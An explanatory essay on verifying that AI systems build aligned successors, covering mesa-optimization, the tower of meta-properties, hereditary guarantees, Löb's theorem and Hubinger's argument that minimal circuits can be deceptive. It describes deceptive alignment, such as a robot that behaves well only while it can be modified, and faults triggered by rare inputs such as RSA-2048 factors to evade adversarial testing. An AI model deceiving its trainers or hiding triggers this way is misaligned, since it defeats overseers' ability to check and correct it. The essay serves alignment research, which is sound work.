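# Löb's theorem and the tower of properties needed to verify that an AI system will build aligned optimizers

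## What is to be verified when an AI system builds optimizers?

An optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or designs for the ones that score well on some objective. Some AI systems build optimizers by training models, writing search programs, or running a search inside their own computation. A developer who has found such a system's behaviour acceptable still has to check the optimizers it builds, and then whatever those build. The subject draws on machine learning and on mathematical logic, which is used to study what a proof about these systems could establish. The central logical result is Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, which limits what a reasoner can prove about reasoning as strong as its own.

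Suppose a company's training process produces a model, A. In the course of its work, A builds another optimizer, B, and B later builds C. A might train B by choosing data and an objective and running a learning algorithm. It might write B as ordinary code, such as a delivery planner with an explicit search procedure. Or B might exist only while A runs, as a search within A's computation that answers one request and leaves only the answer behind. All three count as building, and in each case B is a *successor* of A.

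### From the training process to A

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for the first step of the chain. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally, using an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, since its designer did the optimizing. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for those that score better. In the chain above, it is the *base optimizer*, the process that selects A, and the score it uses is the *base objective*.

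If A itself plans or searches, it is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to rank its options is its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network A, not to a smaller agent inside it. A need not be a mesa-optimizer, since a network can perform well by using learned heuristics without searching.

Programmers write down the base objective. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective; training finds one that happens to work. On the simplifying assumption that A acts optimally by its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues put the relation in two lines:

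```
θ*  = argmax_θ  E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
π_θ = argmax_π  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

Here θ is A's parameters, and π_θ is the policy (the rule from situations to actions) that A follows with those parameters. In the first line, the base optimizer chooses parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on the base objective. In the second, A chooses its policy by the mesa-objective. Because O_mesa does not appear in the first line, the base optimizer can select any mesa-objective that produces high-scoring behaviour in training. *Inner alignment* is the match between the two objectives, while outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

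Their toy case is a maze in which A earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door during training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, A may go to the door, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects. Richer training data would help here, but it doesn't always help. Suppose a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. The timing shows that the reward is for lighting the lamp. But a model whose objective is to press the button and a model whose objective is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can, so a process that selects on behaviour cannot distinguish them.

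If A trains B, B may learn a different objective from the one A trained it on, just as A may have when the company trained it. But A may also be an intelligent agent that decides to create another, a case that Hubinger and colleagues set aside, while noting that some of their points carry over. They mostly treated the base optimizer as a plain algorithm, whereas A may choose B's objective carefully, carelessly, or to serve an end of its own. If A writes B as explicit code, anyone can read the objective in it, so the gap between trained-on and learned objectives does not arise in that form. A could still write down the wrong objective or introduce a bug.

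### Property P: never acting unacceptably

Requiring A to always perform well would be too strict. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a weaker requirement, which he called acceptability, and Hubinger adopted it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The definition of acceptability has to meet two conditions. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers should have nothing left to worry about. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard training problem much harder.

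These conditions constrain a definition but don't provide one. They are in tension, because the first favors a strict standard and the second a lenient one. In Hubinger's reading, honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. The standard might rule out deception or resistance to correction by the people in charge.

Whether A's behaviour is acceptable can depend on what went on inside the system as well as on its output. Suppose A plans deliveries and reports a slow route as the fastest. The same report is acceptable if A made it because its map is out of date, but not if A had computed that the route is slow and made the report anyway because slow routes serve some other objective it has picked up.

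*Property P* stands for whatever standard of this kind the developers choose. A system has P if it never acts unacceptably on any input. Testing can show that a system lacks P by finding one input on which it acts unacceptably, but however many inputs the system passes, it could still fail on one that wasn't tested.

### Why a good record in training does not establish P

One obvious approach is to include acceptability in the training score, so that A loses points whenever it misbehaves. Hubinger thinks some such penalty is almost certainly part of any safe system, but he points out that it gives a weak guarantee. The guarantee holds on average, and only while the situations A meets in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

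His calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* shows how weak, even when everything else is favourable. Assume that A behaves acceptably at each step with some fixed probability p, each step independent of the rest. Start with no opinion about p (a uniform prior between 0 and 1) and then observe m training steps without a failure. The updated density for p is (m + 1)pᵐ. The probability that n further steps in use also pass without a failure is the integral of (m + 1)pᵐ⁺ⁿ from 0 to 1, which comes to (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). The probability of at least one failure in use is therefore

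```
n / (m + n + 1)
```

After a million clean training steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over ten thousand steps of use and about one half over a million. A clean training record therefore supports confidence in safety only for a period of use that is short compared with the training, and successful systems are used for longer than that.

The assumption that training and use look alike is also false in practice. The plainest reason, which Hubinger gave on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, is that the date advances and the world changes. He argued that continued training after release does not remove the difficulty, because the model still has to handle each new situation before anyone can correct it. That is tolerable when the errors are recoverable, but P is meant for errors that are not.

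A harder case is a model that behaves well in training *because* it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. The base objective rewards the robot for reaching the left corner, but its mesa-objective is to reach the right corner in as many episodes as possible. The training process can modify the robot only after the first two of five episodes. If the robot goes right at once, the training process changes its objective, and it reaches the right corner only once. If it goes left twice and then right, it reaches the right corner three times. The second plan is better by the robot's own objective, and it also satisfies the base objective in both of the episodes after which the robot could be modified.

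The example makes strong assumptions: the robot knows all these facts, its objective extends beyond the current episode, and it expects the threat of modification to end. The paper names the last two as necessary conditions, along with some knowledge of the objective that training selects for. This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't estimate how often training would produce such a system. But it shows that a system with the wrong objective can have a perfect record, and that possibility alone is a problem when the property to be verified must hold without exception.

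### Testing, inspecting and proving

There are broadly three ways to find out whether A has P. One is *testing*, which means running A on chosen inputs and looking at the results. In adversarial training, a stronger form of testing, a person or a second model searches for inputs on which A misbehaves, and A is then trained on those inputs.

Christiano gives an example of a fault that such a search can miss. Suppose A misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has yet factored. A tester would have to factor the number to trigger the fault, but A can recognise the factors just by multiplying them, and someone may well publish them one day. A fault can also be hard to find simply because it is rare. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, explains that if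 a deceptive model behaves differently from a harmless one only very rarely, adversarial training will probably not find an input that distinguishes them.

*Inspecting* means looking at how A computes its outputs. In principle, this could distinguish the door-seeker from the red-seeker without showing A a blue door. It depends on reading the network correctly, and Hubinger and colleagues worried that the inspector might have to be better at finding problems than A is at hiding them. They added that if the inspector is itself a trained model, the same doubt may apply to it. ARC has pursued the related idea of estimating from A's internals how often A would cause a catastrophe, and training until the estimate is acceptably small. This could detect a danger too rare for any test to trigger, but it would only show that catastrophes are estimated to be rare, while P requires that there be none.

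*Proving* means deriving the statement "A has P" by logical steps from a description of A and of the inputs it can receive. A proof covers every input at once, including one that holds the factors of RSA-2048. But proof is difficult. Someone has to express P as a formula, and nobody has an agreed formula for "deceives". The proof must also account for the full complexity of the network. Hubinger and colleagues mentioned, as an extreme possibility, a base optimizer that proves properties of the models it selects, but in 2019 they judged methods of this general kind out of reach. Proof is still worth studying as the limiting case, since it is the only one of these checks that could fully establish the "never" in P.

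### What a proof establishes

A *formal theory*, T, consists of a precise language, a fixed set of axioms and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction. A *proof* in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check such a list mechanically.

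A theory about numbers is also a theory about programs, because code, inputs and the step-by-step record of a computation are all finite strings of symbols, and a fixed scheme can assign a number to every string. "Program A, given input x, outputs y" then becomes a very long statement of arithmetic.

T is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, Peano arithmetic without induction remains consistent when we add the axiom "some number is its own successor", but that axiom is false of the ordinary numbers.

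Whether a safety proof needs its theory to be sound or only consistent depends on the claim being proved. Suppose P is the claim that A never produces an output that some fixed checking program flags as forbidden. If P were false, A would produce a forbidden output on some particular input, and any theory capable of ordinary calculation could prove this by working through the computation. A theory that had also proved P would then contradict itself, so consistency is enough for a "never" claim of this kind. Now suppose the claim is that A will eventually hand back control after a request, with no time limit. No finite wait refutes this claim, so a consistent theory could prove it even if it were false. The theory therefore needs to be sound, at least for claims of that form.

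Proofs are also finite strings, so they too have numbers, and checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. The sentence "some number encodes a proof of φ in T" is therefore itself a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate it □φ and call □ the *provability predicate*. It lets T prove things about what T proves. φ might concern what B does on a certain input, while □φ concerns only whether a proof of φ exists. Someone who believes T is sound will readily infer φ from □φ. Löb's theorem settles whether T itself can justify this inference, which matters in practice if A has to judge a successor that acts on its own proofs.

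Suppose the best case, in which someone has proved in a sound theory that A has P. Building B is one of A's acts, so the proof rules out that A knowingly builds a deceiver. But A can make an honest mistake and still have P. For example, A could train B in good faith in mazes where all the doors are red, and end up with a B that pursues red objects. The proof would contain no error, and B might still do things that nobody would accept. Hubinger describes a closely related difficulty as one of "forwarding" a guarantee about the training process to whatever the trained model itself learns to run. One could also require A to build only successors that have P, but a requirement on B doesn't cover C, and each further requirement leaves out the next generation.

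## Why might one check call for an endless series of checks?

Hubinger raised the problem of "forwarding" a guarantee in 2019, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, as one of several hard cases for his plan to train models that always behave acceptably. A model can have the right objective and still search for solutions in a way that goes wrong. Before raising the problem, he and his colleagues had mostly assumed that a model with the right objective would be safe.

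His example is a model that has learned to do machine learning itself. It searches for the policy with the lowest expected error and then uses that policy. Suppose the developers have a strong guarantee that this model won't deceive them. The guarantee might not extend to the policy, because the policy comes out of the model's own search. The model selects policies by their results, as gradient descent selected the model, and it can go wrong in the same way.

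Hubinger adds a more sinister case, in which an already deceptive model picks a search method likely to produce policies that share its aims. That choice would itself be misbehaviour, so the model lacks P, and a good enough check would catch it. The honest case is harder, because the model has done nothing unacceptable. Hubinger also had a theoretical example of such a failure, involving the smallest circuits that solve a task.

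### The tower

Forwarding carries a guarantee one step, from A to B. If B builds C, the guarantee has to make the same step again, and each step calls for a new property of A. For any system x, and for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
P0(x)      means:  x has P
P(n+1)(x)  means:  every successor that x builds has Pn
```

P1 is *Pmeta*, P2 is *Pmetameta*, and the endless series is the *tower*. Since P covers every input a system could receive, "builds" has to cover every successor that x would build on some input.

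Pn(x) means that every descendant exactly n generations below x has P. Pmetameta, for example, covers only the successors of A's successors, so it could be true even if A and everything A builds directly were unacceptable. A system that builds nothing has all the meta-properties automatically, because it has no descendants that could lack P.

The line of systems could be extended to four. A, the company's model, writes B, a program that trains delivery planners. B trains C, a planner for one city. C trains D, a separate program that tells customers when to expect their parcels, and mistakenly scores D by how pleased customers are with the promised time. D learns to promise times that, by its own calculations, no van can keep. Of the four systems, only D is unacceptable, and D doesn't build any other systems.

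| System | P | Pmeta | Pmetameta | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes |

Developers who checked A for P, Pmeta and Pmetameta would get three passes, all of them correct, and customers would still get false promises. (It matters that D runs separately. If D were a search inside C, its promises would also be C's outputs, and a check on C might catch them.)

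Checking A for P3 as well would expose D. But in a line of five systems where only the last is unacceptable, the first would still pass that check. In general, if only the last of n + 2 systems is unacceptable, the first has P0 through Pn but fails P(n+1). So however many levels the developers check, passing them all does not imply passing the next.

A finite number of levels can be enough if the developers know more about the systems involved. If every successor gets at most half of its builder's computing budget, the line ends when the budget is too small to run anything, and the developers need to check only the levels up to that point. Searches nested inside a single run of a network face roughly this kind of limit, but programs that can run on new hardware do not. The number of levels is also bounded if only N different systems can occur and each always builds the same successors. The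 shortest line from A to an unacceptable descendant never repeats a system, so it has at most N − 1 steps, and checking P0 to P(N−1) would be enough. However, N is far too large for this bound to be useful for programs of realistic size.

### Could a fault really wait that long?

D's fault came from an ordinary error in choosing a score, which a builder could make in any generation. A fault can also appear late because something delays it. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asks whether a training method that penalises long computations would keep out dangerous programs. One reason for doubt is that a program might need a long calculation before it can misbehave, such as recovering a password from its scrambled form. If a single program has to stay in use for years anyway, it can spread the calculation over those years. A line of successors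 could divide up such a calculation in the same way, each passing its partial result to the next. A check that covered a fixed number of generations would miss a fault that came later.

*Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) had already described a fault that passes between generations. The essay sketches a learning system in which programs select other programs over many rounds, each round using the standards written into the programs of the round before. Demski noticed that harmful programs in the starting set could select innocent-looking but deadly ones for the next round and then vanish, having achieved their aims through subtle bugs in all the later rounds. Feedback against the harmful programs would have no effect, because none of them would be left to remove.

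These cases are hypothetical, and they don't show that a fault in the fourth generation is likely. Demski argues in the *Prospectus* that the core of the inner alignment problem is the lack of an argument ruling out misaligned mesa-optimizers, and that stories about how one might arise only illustrate this gap. A commenter objected that "we can't yet rule them out" is a poor reason to prioritize a danger without a plausible case that it will arise. Demski conceded that he had oversold the point. The positive case he found most convincing was a broad one, that the models training searches through include mesa-optimizers and that some of these would score well.

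The argument for the tower has a similar limit. The table proves that three correct checks leave a gap, but how much the gap matters depends on how often builders make mistakes like C's, which logic alone can't determine.

### Builders that check what they build

Pmeta is true of A whenever all of A's successors have P, whether through A's care or by luck. We can also think about the levels in terms of what A is disposed to do. A is a *verifier of P* if it checks every proposed successor for P and builds only those that pass. A verifier of verifiers builds only successors that it has found to be verifiers of P, and the series continues upward as the tower does.

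A system can have Pmeta without being a verifier, for example because it never builds anything. Even a diligent verifier can lack Pmeta if its check consists of tests and B fails on an input that the verifier didn't try. But if the check is sound, meaning that only systems with the property pass it, then a verifier of P has Pmeta, and a verifier of verifiers has Pmetameta. A verifier of verifiers should also check for P, or it may build a B that checks its own successors carefully but lies to customers.

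Dispositions are attractive because A's habit of checking is already present in A, so the developers have some chance of finding it by inspection, whereas Pmetameta is a claim about systems that may not exist for years. But the developers then have to ask whether the check is any good, and if the checker is itself a product of training, that question starts another regress.

*Learning Normativity* describes this regress for learning systems. Demski wants people to be able to correct a system's answers and also, through what he calls process-level feedback, how it reaches them. In one obvious design, level 1 produces the answers and level 2 uses people's feedback about level 1 to adjust it. But level 2 then has an inner alignment problem that nothing in the design corrects, and a third level added to correct it would have the same problem. As part of a wider proposal for learning at all levels,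 Demski suggests using a single level that can accept feedback about itself.

In the comments, a reply that appears to be Hubinger's agreed that process-level feedback is necessary for inner alignment and proposed that a human overseer with access to an earlier version of the model provide it. The model would train on the overseer's verdicts and also to imitate how the overseer reaches them. It would thus learn to do the checking itself, and the overseer would improve as the model did. Demski answered that he wanted a general theory of how a system should generalise from such feedback, preferably with provable limits on the system's losses.

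The exchange, from November 2020, is about levels of overseers above a system. It does not set out the tower of properties P, Pmeta and Pmetameta, which concerns the generations of systems that follow one. The two problems become the same when the builder is also the overseer, because A then has to judge B partly by how well B will judge C.

Hubinger had described the overseers' regress a year earlier in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He considered making the adversary, the part that searches for misbehaviour, a separate system from the model. The developers would then need another system to guarantee that the adversary was acceptable. He suggested restricting the adversary's task so tightly that it could not learn complex deception from its data, for instance by training it only to produce proofs. This seems to be the right kind of solution, because a regress of checkers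 can stop at any checker that people have good reason to trust without a further one. A program that checks finished proofs line by line is about as good a candidate as there is, since it can catch a bad proof even if the prover is untrustworthy.

### One property in place of infinitely many

Nobody can work through infinitely many levels one at a time, and a proof, being a finite list, cannot contain a separate argument for each of them. But a single statement can cover them all. Call y a *descendant* of x if some finite line of systems leads from x to y, with each system building the next. The *hereditary property*, H, is then:

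```
H(x)  means:  x has P, and every descendant of x has P
```

A system x has H if and only if it has every property in the tower, because Pn(x) covers the descendants n generations down, and every descendant is some finite number of generations down. In the delivery example, A, B, C and D all lack H because each of them either is D or has D as a descendant. If the developers could have checked A for H, they would have needed no other check.

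A formal theory such as Peano arithmetic can express H if it has formulas for "x has P" and "x builds y". A finite line of systems can be encoded as a number, just as a proof can, so H(x) can be defined without an infinite list, as a statement about every number that encodes a line starting at x.

A system has H exactly when it has P and all its successors have H, but this statement is not enough to define H. In an endless line of systems that all have P, the statement holds if every system has H, and it also holds if none does. Under the definition in terms of finite lines, they all have H.

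A commenter on Peter Barnett's *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, an essay that sorts alignment problems into levels by generation, used the same word for a related idea, writing that solutions to inner alignment should be "hereditary". A model should have a technique for creating optimizers that aligns the new optimizer and also teaches it the technique. Both parts are necessary because if model A aligned optimizer B without teaching it the technique, B might not be able to align C, the optimizer it builds next.

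Barnett replied that a model might have the right objective but pursue it unreliably, and so create a misaligned optimizer by mistake. He thought this was most likely partway through training, when a model can make another optimizer but isn't yet clever enough to control it. If he is right, a model that has been taught the technique must also be competent enough to carry it out.

### The inductive step

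H reduces the infinite list to one statement, but we still have to show that it is true of A. The natural method is mathematical induction, which here means showing that A is aligned and that an aligned system builds only aligned systems.

If "all right" simply means "has H", the second part is true by definition, since B's descendants are all descendants of A. But the first part, that A has H, is then the very thing to be shown. A useful argument needs some other condition, Q, that the developers can establish by studying A alone:

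```
1.  A has Q.
2.  Every system with Q has P.
3.  Every system with Q builds only systems with Q.
```

These three statements imply that all of A's descendants have Q, so they all have P, and A therefore has H. The third statement is the *inductive step*, and it now contains most of the difficulty that the tower spread over infinitely many levels.

Sometimes the step is easy. Suppose a program K has P and builds only exact copies of itself. Let Q be "is a copy of K". All three statements hold, and a finite amount of work covers every generation. The same is true if K chooses its successors from a fixed list of programs, provided the developers have verified the whole list and no program on it builds anything outside the list.

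But a successor is usually built to be something that does not exist yet, so nobody can write the list in advance. Q has to describe the builder's standards instead, roughly as "has P, and builds only what it has verified to have Q". Q now appears in its own description, but logicians know how to handle this sort of self-reference. The harder problem is that the inductive step now depends on whether verification can be trusted. If B has verified that C has Q, then C must really have Q. To approve B, A must therefore approve B's methods of verification, including the ones B will use to judge C's methods. If A works by proof and B is its equal, A has to accept that whatever B proves is true, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this.

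When a model helps to oversee itself, a model that has already gone wrong will make a bad overseer. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes a weaker requirement that may be enough while a model is still in training. Oversight has to work only along the paths that training could actually take, not on every possible model. If the overseer relies on an older version of the model that the developers trust, the model only has to change too little between inspections to fool that version. When a fault turns up, the overseer searches back through the model's history, halving the range each time, until it finds where the fault came in. Training resumes from just before that point, with a correction.

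This is also an induction, in which confidence in one version supports confidence in the next. For successors, it suggests that the inductive step need only cover systems that A and its descendants would actually build. But Hubinger's argument depends on short steps. Training changes a model a little at a time, so there is always a slightly older version to consult. If A writes a planner from scratch, the planner may have nothing in common with A, and there are no intermediate versions to inspect.

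## Can a guarantee hold for a model and fail for what it builds?

The inductive step needs a condition that passes from a system to everything it builds. One candidate is small size. Deceiving a training process takes extra computation, so developers might hope that the smallest program able to do a job would not be deceptive. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that it can be deceptive if it solves problems by learning, because the smallest program that searches for a solution need not find the smallest solution. His argument is the best-developed theoretical case of a guarantee that holds for a model but not for what the model builds.

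### Christiano's question

In 2018 Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for an optimizer with goals of its own. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. He had in mind a form of deceptive alignment in which a daemon predicts well only so that it will be selected.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether to predict well. If we replace that reasoning with the answer "yes", we get a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well and can never decide to predict badly.

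He had no proof and saw obstacles to finding one. Nobody had a clean definition of a daemon, and in an extreme case, cryptography could scramble the daemon's reasoning so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. As a commenter pointed out, the smaller circuit only has to exist, so nobody needs an efficient way to find it. But the most natural kind of proof would show how to construct the circuit, and scrambling makes such a proof much harder to find.

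Other commenters described tasks that include an adversary. Suppose the task is to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. A circuit that does this well may have to contain a model of the opponent. If the opponent knows which games the developers use for training, it can play differently in later games, so that the circuit wins in training and loses afterwards. Similarly, a circuit whose task is to simulate any program it receives will simulate a scheming agent if someone supplies one as input.

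In these cases the agent comes from the task, not from selecting for small size. Christiano agreed that the question had to exclude such problems. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* limits its version of the conjecture to tasks "that do not require deception to solve". This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes some useful work. For example, a system that detects fraud may need to model people who deceive.

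### Combining many tasks into one

Hubinger's argument is about tasks without a built-in adversary. He represents a task T as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving between states, and a reward for each action. V_T(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π. A policy is deceptive if it behaves deceptively in any state. Hubinger uses "deceptively" to mean a malign failure in a new situation, whether or not the model planned it.

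```
1. Take a set S of tasks. Let L be the smallest circuit
   whose average reward over S is at least B.
2. Assume: L searches for a policy that suits the task
   it faces, and then runs that policy.
3. Assume: on some task in S, the policy that L finds
   and runs is deceptive.
4. Define one large task T*: draw a task from S at
   random, each equally likely, and carry it out.
5. For every π, V_T*(π) is the average of V_T(π) over S.
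   So L is also the smallest circuit that scores at
   least B on T*.
6. L is deceptive in some state of T*.
```

The conclusion is that there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. The proof, in lines 4 to 6, is correct, but it shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for one task. (The converse is trivial, because one task is a set with one member.) A commenter observed that the proof would work for any property in place of deception, and that it never uses the assumption that L searches. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general. He had included the search because it makes the assumption of a deceptive outcome plausible.

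Suppose that deception takes extra computation because a deceptive model has to check whether it is still in training. The smallest circuit for a single task would then have no spare gates for the check. But the size of L includes both the search and the policy it finds and runs. As an invented example, suppose a quick search uses 1,000 gates and finds a policy that needs 50 to run, while a thorough search uses 5,000 and finds one that needs 30. The totals are 1,050 and 5,030, so the smallest circuit uses the quick search and runs the larger policy, whose 20 extra gates could contain the check.

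Which search is better depends on how often L uses the policy it finds. If L applied the policy to a thousand cases after each search, and every application counted toward the total, the thorough search would have the lower total, 35,000 against 51,000. The argument is therefore strongest when L uses the result of each search for only a few decisions.

The spare gates make deception possible, but the argument also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on some task. Hubinger supports this assumption with Christiano's earlier argument about simple programs. Many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple objectives, and many of those would perform well in training because being selected would further their objectives. Most possible objectives are not the intended one, so the simplest program that solves a hard task is unlikely to be aligned. If real data mostly follow simple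 patterns, a fast search must somewhat favor simple policies, and the same danger arises. This argument relies on the number of possible objectives without showing how an actual search would weigh them, so the deceptive outcome remains an assumption.

Even without an inner search, small size may offer less protection than it seems to. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive model with memory can store what it has worked out about the training objective and look it up later, which takes less computation than working it out again each time.

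Hubinger notes that L is in a sense an honest builder, since it does its best to find and run a policy that solves the problem. L is as small as possible, but its policy need not be. Because L runs the policy internally, the policy's outputs are also L's, so L itself lacks P. This is the theoretical example behind his "forwarding" problem. A different measure for ranking programs might avoid the failure if the best program by that measure searched only for programs that were also best by it. Hubinger left open which measures would work. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers several further proposals, and its appendix includes an approach that failed.

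Christiano later called the argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He then asked whether selecting for small circuits could itself cause deception, or whether some other process always causes it. In Hubinger's example, the deception comes from an unsafe search inside the model. Christiano therefore still had some hope for penalties on computation if training also encourages the model to take the same precaution in its own searches, but he was unsure whether this would work.

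### Would the smallest circuit learn at all?

Hubinger's argument assumes that L searches, and the main objection is to this assumption. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but a process that selects from all possible circuits doesn't have that limitation. One commenter therefore expected the process to remove the search and keep only its result, just as it was supposed to remove deception. The smallest circuit might look up the answer in a table, or identify the task and go straight to the best policy for it.

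Hubinger answered that this would stop working as the number of tasks grew. A table needs new entries for each task, whereas a learning algorithm can handle another task without getting bigger. A circuit also has to contain the whole table, even though it uses only one entry at a time. His example was finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. For a large enough set of such functions, he thought it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table would do worse than learning if the inputs were unlimited, but still expected good heuristics to do better.

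Rough arithmetic supports Hubinger on tables. A table for inputs of n bits can need 2ⁿ entries. A program that runs for t steps can become a circuit of roughly t² gates, so a learning algorithm that takes n³ steps can become a circuit of about n⁶ gates. For n = 100, the circuit would have about 10¹² gates, while the table could need about 10³⁰ entries. The circuit's size advantage can disappear if the search itself takes exponentially many steps.

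The heuristics are harder to rule out. Proving that L learns requires showing that no cleverly compressed direct solution is smaller, and such lower bounds on circuit size are notoriously difficult to prove. The assumption is plausible for sufficiently varied tasks, but nobody has proved it for a natural set of them.

### Would gradient descent find such a program?

In practice, developers fix a network's size before training, so training does not select the smallest circuit. Hubinger noted that his example does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that gradient descent is much less likely to produce inner search than people commonly believe.

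Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training tends to favor simple policies, and that a compact way to encode a complicated policy is to encode an objective and a search for actions that score well on it. The essay replies that a short program can take extremely long to run. Gradient descent looks for the best approximate solution that fits within a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Computation used to compare candidate actions can't be used to run a better policy, so a trained network may be closer to a bundle of heuristics than to a search.

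The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcut to exploit and a network might learn to search. Its argument also depends on defining search narrowly, as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that search means any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People do this while directly considering very few candidates.

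Wentworth's broader meaning is the relevant one for guarantees. Hubinger's argument needs only a model that arrives at a policy while running, by a process that sometimes arrives at a bad one. When asked how the two arguments fit together, the essay's author said they were mostly separate, because Hubinger was asking whether a penalty on computation can completely rule out deception, while the essay was about what usually happens. The author also thought a similar construction might work for small parameter values, the property that gradient descent does favor. So if the essay is right, networks that search internally are less common than Hubinger's argument might suggest, but developers still can't assume that a given network doesn't search internally.

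### Networks that learn from their input

Large language models can often learn a new task from examples in their input, with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that training has produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, and several groups have tested whether networks run such algorithms.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues examined this explanation in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next observation in synthetic sequences from simple dynamical systems. They hypothesized that, as the network reads a sequence s₁, s₂, ..., it fits a small linear model Φ that turns each observation into a prediction of the next. At time t, the fitting would reduce the squared error on everything so far:

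```
L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖ s_(i+1) − Φ s_i ‖²      (i = 1, ..., t−1)
```

Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives this prediction for the next observation:

```
Φ s_t = η Σ (s_i · s_t) s_(i+1)        (i = 1, ..., t−1)
```

The formula compares the present observation with each earlier one and adds up what came next each time, giving more weight to closer matches. A transformer's attention layers calculate such weighted sums. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer with the right weights performs the gradient step exactly if each input item already combines an observation with the one before it.

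The trained networks received observations one at a time, so the theory predicted that their early layers would learn to combine them. The researchers checked this with linear probes, simple decoders that test whether a given piece of information can be read from a network's internal activity. At step 50, a probe on the first layer could recover the observation from step 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier ones. When each observation revealed only part of the system's state, so that the network needed more history, probes could recover the observations from steps 46 to 49. From these and further tests, the researchers concluded that ordinary next-step training had produced a gradient-based learner spread across several layers, at least in the settings they studied.

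This supports the assumption that a network can learn internally without anyone designing it to, but it provides no evidence that the products of such learning have goals. The inner learner reduces prediction error, which is also what training rewards, so there is no sign of misalignment. Φ is a grid of numbers that converts one observation into a guess at the next. It doesn't plan or build anything further. Even the inner learner is a borderline mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The attention layer in the construction above carries out the gradient step without representing L_t.

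*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) examines what training produces, rather than what a layer could compute. It proves that a one-layer linear transformer will learn to perform one step of gradient descent if the starting points of its training sequences satisfy a certain condition. A stronger condition is necessary and sufficient for this inner learner to recover the true distribution of the data. Training can therefore produce an inner learner that carries out its algorithm correctly but still reaches the wrong answer, even without a hostile objective.

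More recent work on pretrained language models complicates the gradient descent explanation. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. The 75 settings all had four hidden states but varied in how random the process was and in whether it used two, four or eight symbols. For each setting, the researchers generated 4,096 sequences and tested the models' predictions after up to 4,096 symbols.

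As the models saw more of a sequence, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knows the true process, though not in every setting. But no single known algorithm matched the models across all settings and sequence lengths. The remaining candidates were linear predictors based on the last few symbols, predictors based on combinations of those symbols, and spectral methods, which use the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. Some of the linear predictors learn by gradient descent, so the gradient descent explanation may hold in part. The task also differed from the one in 2023, so the results limit the scope of the earlier conclusion but do not refute it.

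Dai and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal activity and found simple signals that causally affect the predictions. In earlier layers, they found that a probe could read information about an algorithm, but later computation bypassed this information. A successful probe, like those in the 2023 experiments, therefore does not by itself show that a network uses what the probe finds.

Another of their experiments bears on whether networks learn internally or just store a direct solution. When they trained a small transformer on sequences from one fixed process, it needed only one layer to learn a nearly optimal fixed rule, which it applied to the most recent symbols. Since the process never changed, the network could store the rule in its parameters instead of relearning it from each sequence. This fits both sides of the exchange over lookup tables, because Hubinger had expected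 training to favor direct solutions until the tasks became numerous and varied.

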